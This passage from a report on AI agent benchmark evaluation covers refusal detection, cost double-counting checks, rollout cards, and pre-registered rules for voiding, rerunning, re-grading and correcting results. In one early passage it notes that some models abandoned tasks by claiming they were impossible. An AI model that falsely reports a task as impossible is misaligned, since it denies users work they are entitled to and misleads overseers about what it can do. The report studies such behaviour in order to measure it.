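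They should also use transcripts that nobody consulted when writing the instructions. Dubois and colleagues built a reader to detect refusals, because searching for words such as "sorry" had missed many of them. The reader's labels were 99% accurate on 400 labelled transcripts. While reviewing those transcripts, they noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and they added this behaviour to the definition of a refusal. The 99% figure applies to the old definition, so checking the reader's accuracy under the new one requires a fresh set of labelled transcripts.

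Two methods can disagree because they cover different material. In the Institute's review, a keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of the transcripts from a model labelled B5, but the automated reader flagged almost nothing from that model. The reader was given only the model's written comments from a sample of tasks, and more than three quarters of B5's comments were blank.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objections that automated transcript reading has the same problems as the evaluation it checks, and that the money might be better spent on more episodes. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task. More episodes would reduce noise, but they would not have revealed HAL's leaked examples.

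### Liu's proposed checks

After auditing HAL and τ²-bench, Liu proposed checks that each need only a few lines of code. The first is to print the graded fraction next to every score. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would not have concluded that a general-purpose scaffold is much worse than a specialised one.

The second check catches costs that the harness counts twice. Liu recommends adding up the costs of only the root spans, which are calls not nested inside another call, and printing the ratio of the total for all calls to this total. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means the harness has counted every call twice.

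Third, the harness should record whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action. Without these labels, researchers have to guess from an action's position in the list, and guessing this way made Liu's first count wrong. The grader should also replay the reference solution in a separate environment or record its actions in a separate list.

Every score should come with the versions of the grader and the task data. When maintainers re-grade old transcripts, they should publish which verdicts changed. The re-grading program should stop if too many replayed tool calls return different results from the original calls. An outside contributor has written this check as an option for τ²-bench, but the maintainers had not added it by early November.

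These checks take little effort and are worth adopting, but each catches a particular kind of error. For example, the fraction of episodes graded would have looked normal in Chen's experiment, where the grader ran on every episode but read a database it had already overwritten.

### The records another team needs

Most projects don't publish even the simplest of these counts. None of the 50 popular repositories that Masters and colleagues examined reports failed or skipped runs next to the score, as mentioned earlier. They also recorded what the code does with such runs instead. One repository handles failures in two ways, which makes 51 cases:

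| What the code does with a failed run | Cases |
|---|---|
| Drops it without a visible count | 31 |
| Includes it in the score as an ordinary result | 11 |
| Logs it somewhere, but not next to the score | 9 |

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately instead of at random, so the result doesn't give an exact rate for the whole field. But if even one in ten repositories reported failures, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including none of them.

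One proposal is for evaluators to publish a rollout card with each set of results. The card contains a record of every episode, including the task, the agent's actions, the changes to the environment, the timing and any failures. It also contains the rule that turned those records into a score, and a list of what that rule ignored or left out. For an agent benchmark, another team would also need the complete prompts and settings, the starting state, the model name that the provider returned, the grader's input and verdict, and the version of every component.

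With these records, other researchers can test how much a score depends on the scoring rule. Masters and colleagues applied different published rules to the same stored outputs. On GPQA and a simple coding test, scores changed by 1 point or less. On τ-bench, they changed by up to 16.9 points, and whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on whether the rule compared the final database or the tool calls. Neither rule is necessarily wrong, but evaluators who choose one after seeing the scores can choose which model ranks higher.

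Publishing a rollout card can expose private data or leak benchmark answers, so a card may omit some material if it states what is missing and why. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts that can't be public. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a card for 1,980 τ-bench episodes takes up about 180 megabytes.

Published results usually contain much less. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the public dashboard described in the paper *Evaluation Cards*, shows that 78% of its benchmark results leave out at least one detail of the setup. The most common omissions are the output length (77%) and the decoding settings (76%). Readers of most of these results could not check for an uneven output cap like Otterson's. The paper covers 635 benchmarks, many of which don't involve agents.

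### Rules for voiding and rerunning episodes

When evaluators find that a fault has spoiled some episodes, they have to decide which to void (discard the verdicts) and which to rerun. They can usually see the scores by then, so they may again look harder for faults in the episodes of a model that scored lower than they hoped. If the same fault lowered the scores of two equally good models by 3 points each, fixing it for only one creates a 3-point gap.

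Rerunning failures can raise a score even when no fault caused them. Suppose 20% of tasks are borderline, and an agent solves each of them half the time. Failures on these tasks will make up about 10% of all episodes. If evaluators find a reason to rerun those failures once, about half of the reruns will succeed, and the score will rise by about 5 percentage points.

Evaluators can prevent this by writing the rules before the run and letting a script apply them to every model:

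- An episode is void if the harness recorded a listed cause, such as a crashed machine or a provider error that remained after the last retry. The verdict plays no part, so successes with the same cause are void too.
- Reaching a limit that the evaluators chose on purpose is not a reason to void an episode.
- The harness reruns every void episode up to a fixed number of times. If the last attempt is also void, the task counts as a failure and appears in a separate count.
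- If more than a set share of any model's episodes are void, the whole run stops until someone finds the cause.
- The evaluators keep the transcripts of void episodes and publish their number for each model.

Rerunning a void episode is usually better than leaving it out, because faults often affect hard tasks more. Suppose an agent solves 90% of a benchmark's 60 easy tasks and 20% of its 40 hard tasks, for a score of 62%. If a fault voids ten of the hard tasks and the evaluators leave them out, the score rises to 66.7%.

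No list will include every fault. When an unexpected one appears, the evaluators should write a rule for handling it before calculating how the rule affects the scores, search every model's episodes for the same fault, and publish the results with and without the rule. Anyone who judges unclear cases should not see the model's name or the verdict.

### Re-grading, rerunning or withdrawing a result

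If the agent worked under the intended conditions and only the verdict or the stored figures are wrong, the evaluators can re-grade the episode without rerunning it. If a fault changed what the agent saw or could do, they have to run the episode again, because the agent might have acted differently without the fault.

| What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The grader did not run, or it applied the wrong rule | Re-grade all stored episodes from every model |
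| The harness added up costs incorrectly | Recalculate them from the records of individual calls |
| The agent had a missing file, a wrong setting or an unintended limit | Repair the fault and rerun the affected episodes |
| The agent could see the answers | Remove the answers and rerun every episode that had access to them |
| The records are incomplete and the model is no longer available | Withdraw the score |

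A re-grade needs its own check, because the new grader may also be wrong. Liu first ran the grader at the recorded end of 1,951 HAL episodes that already had verdicts, and it reproduced every verdict. HAL had used a version of the tasks with three different reference answers out of 50, so Liu graded the episodes with both sets of answers, and the overall results were the same.

Reruns also carry the risk that the model has changed since the first run. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek's R1 under the old name on the day DeepSeek released it. An evaluator who reran some R1 episodes the next day would have mixed two models in one score. Rerunning a few dozen unaffected episodes at the same time can reveal a large change. If much time has passed, it is safer to rerun all the models together.

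### Publishing a correction

A useful correction gives the old and new scores for every model, the cause of the error, the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and the grader versions before and after the fix. τ²-bench's maintainers did much of this for their banking tasks. They also predicted that their grading fixes, apart from one corrected reference answer, would only raise scores, and Liu's re-grade agreed with that prediction.

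The archive should include the correction, so that anyone who downloads the data later also receives it. Liu recommends adding a machine-readable file that lists the known errors, the affected records and how to correct them. For errors in the benchmarks themselves, Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems.

Evaluators should recalculate the uncertainty along with the scores, because a correction can remove a model's false lead without showing that another model is better, as Chen's correction did.
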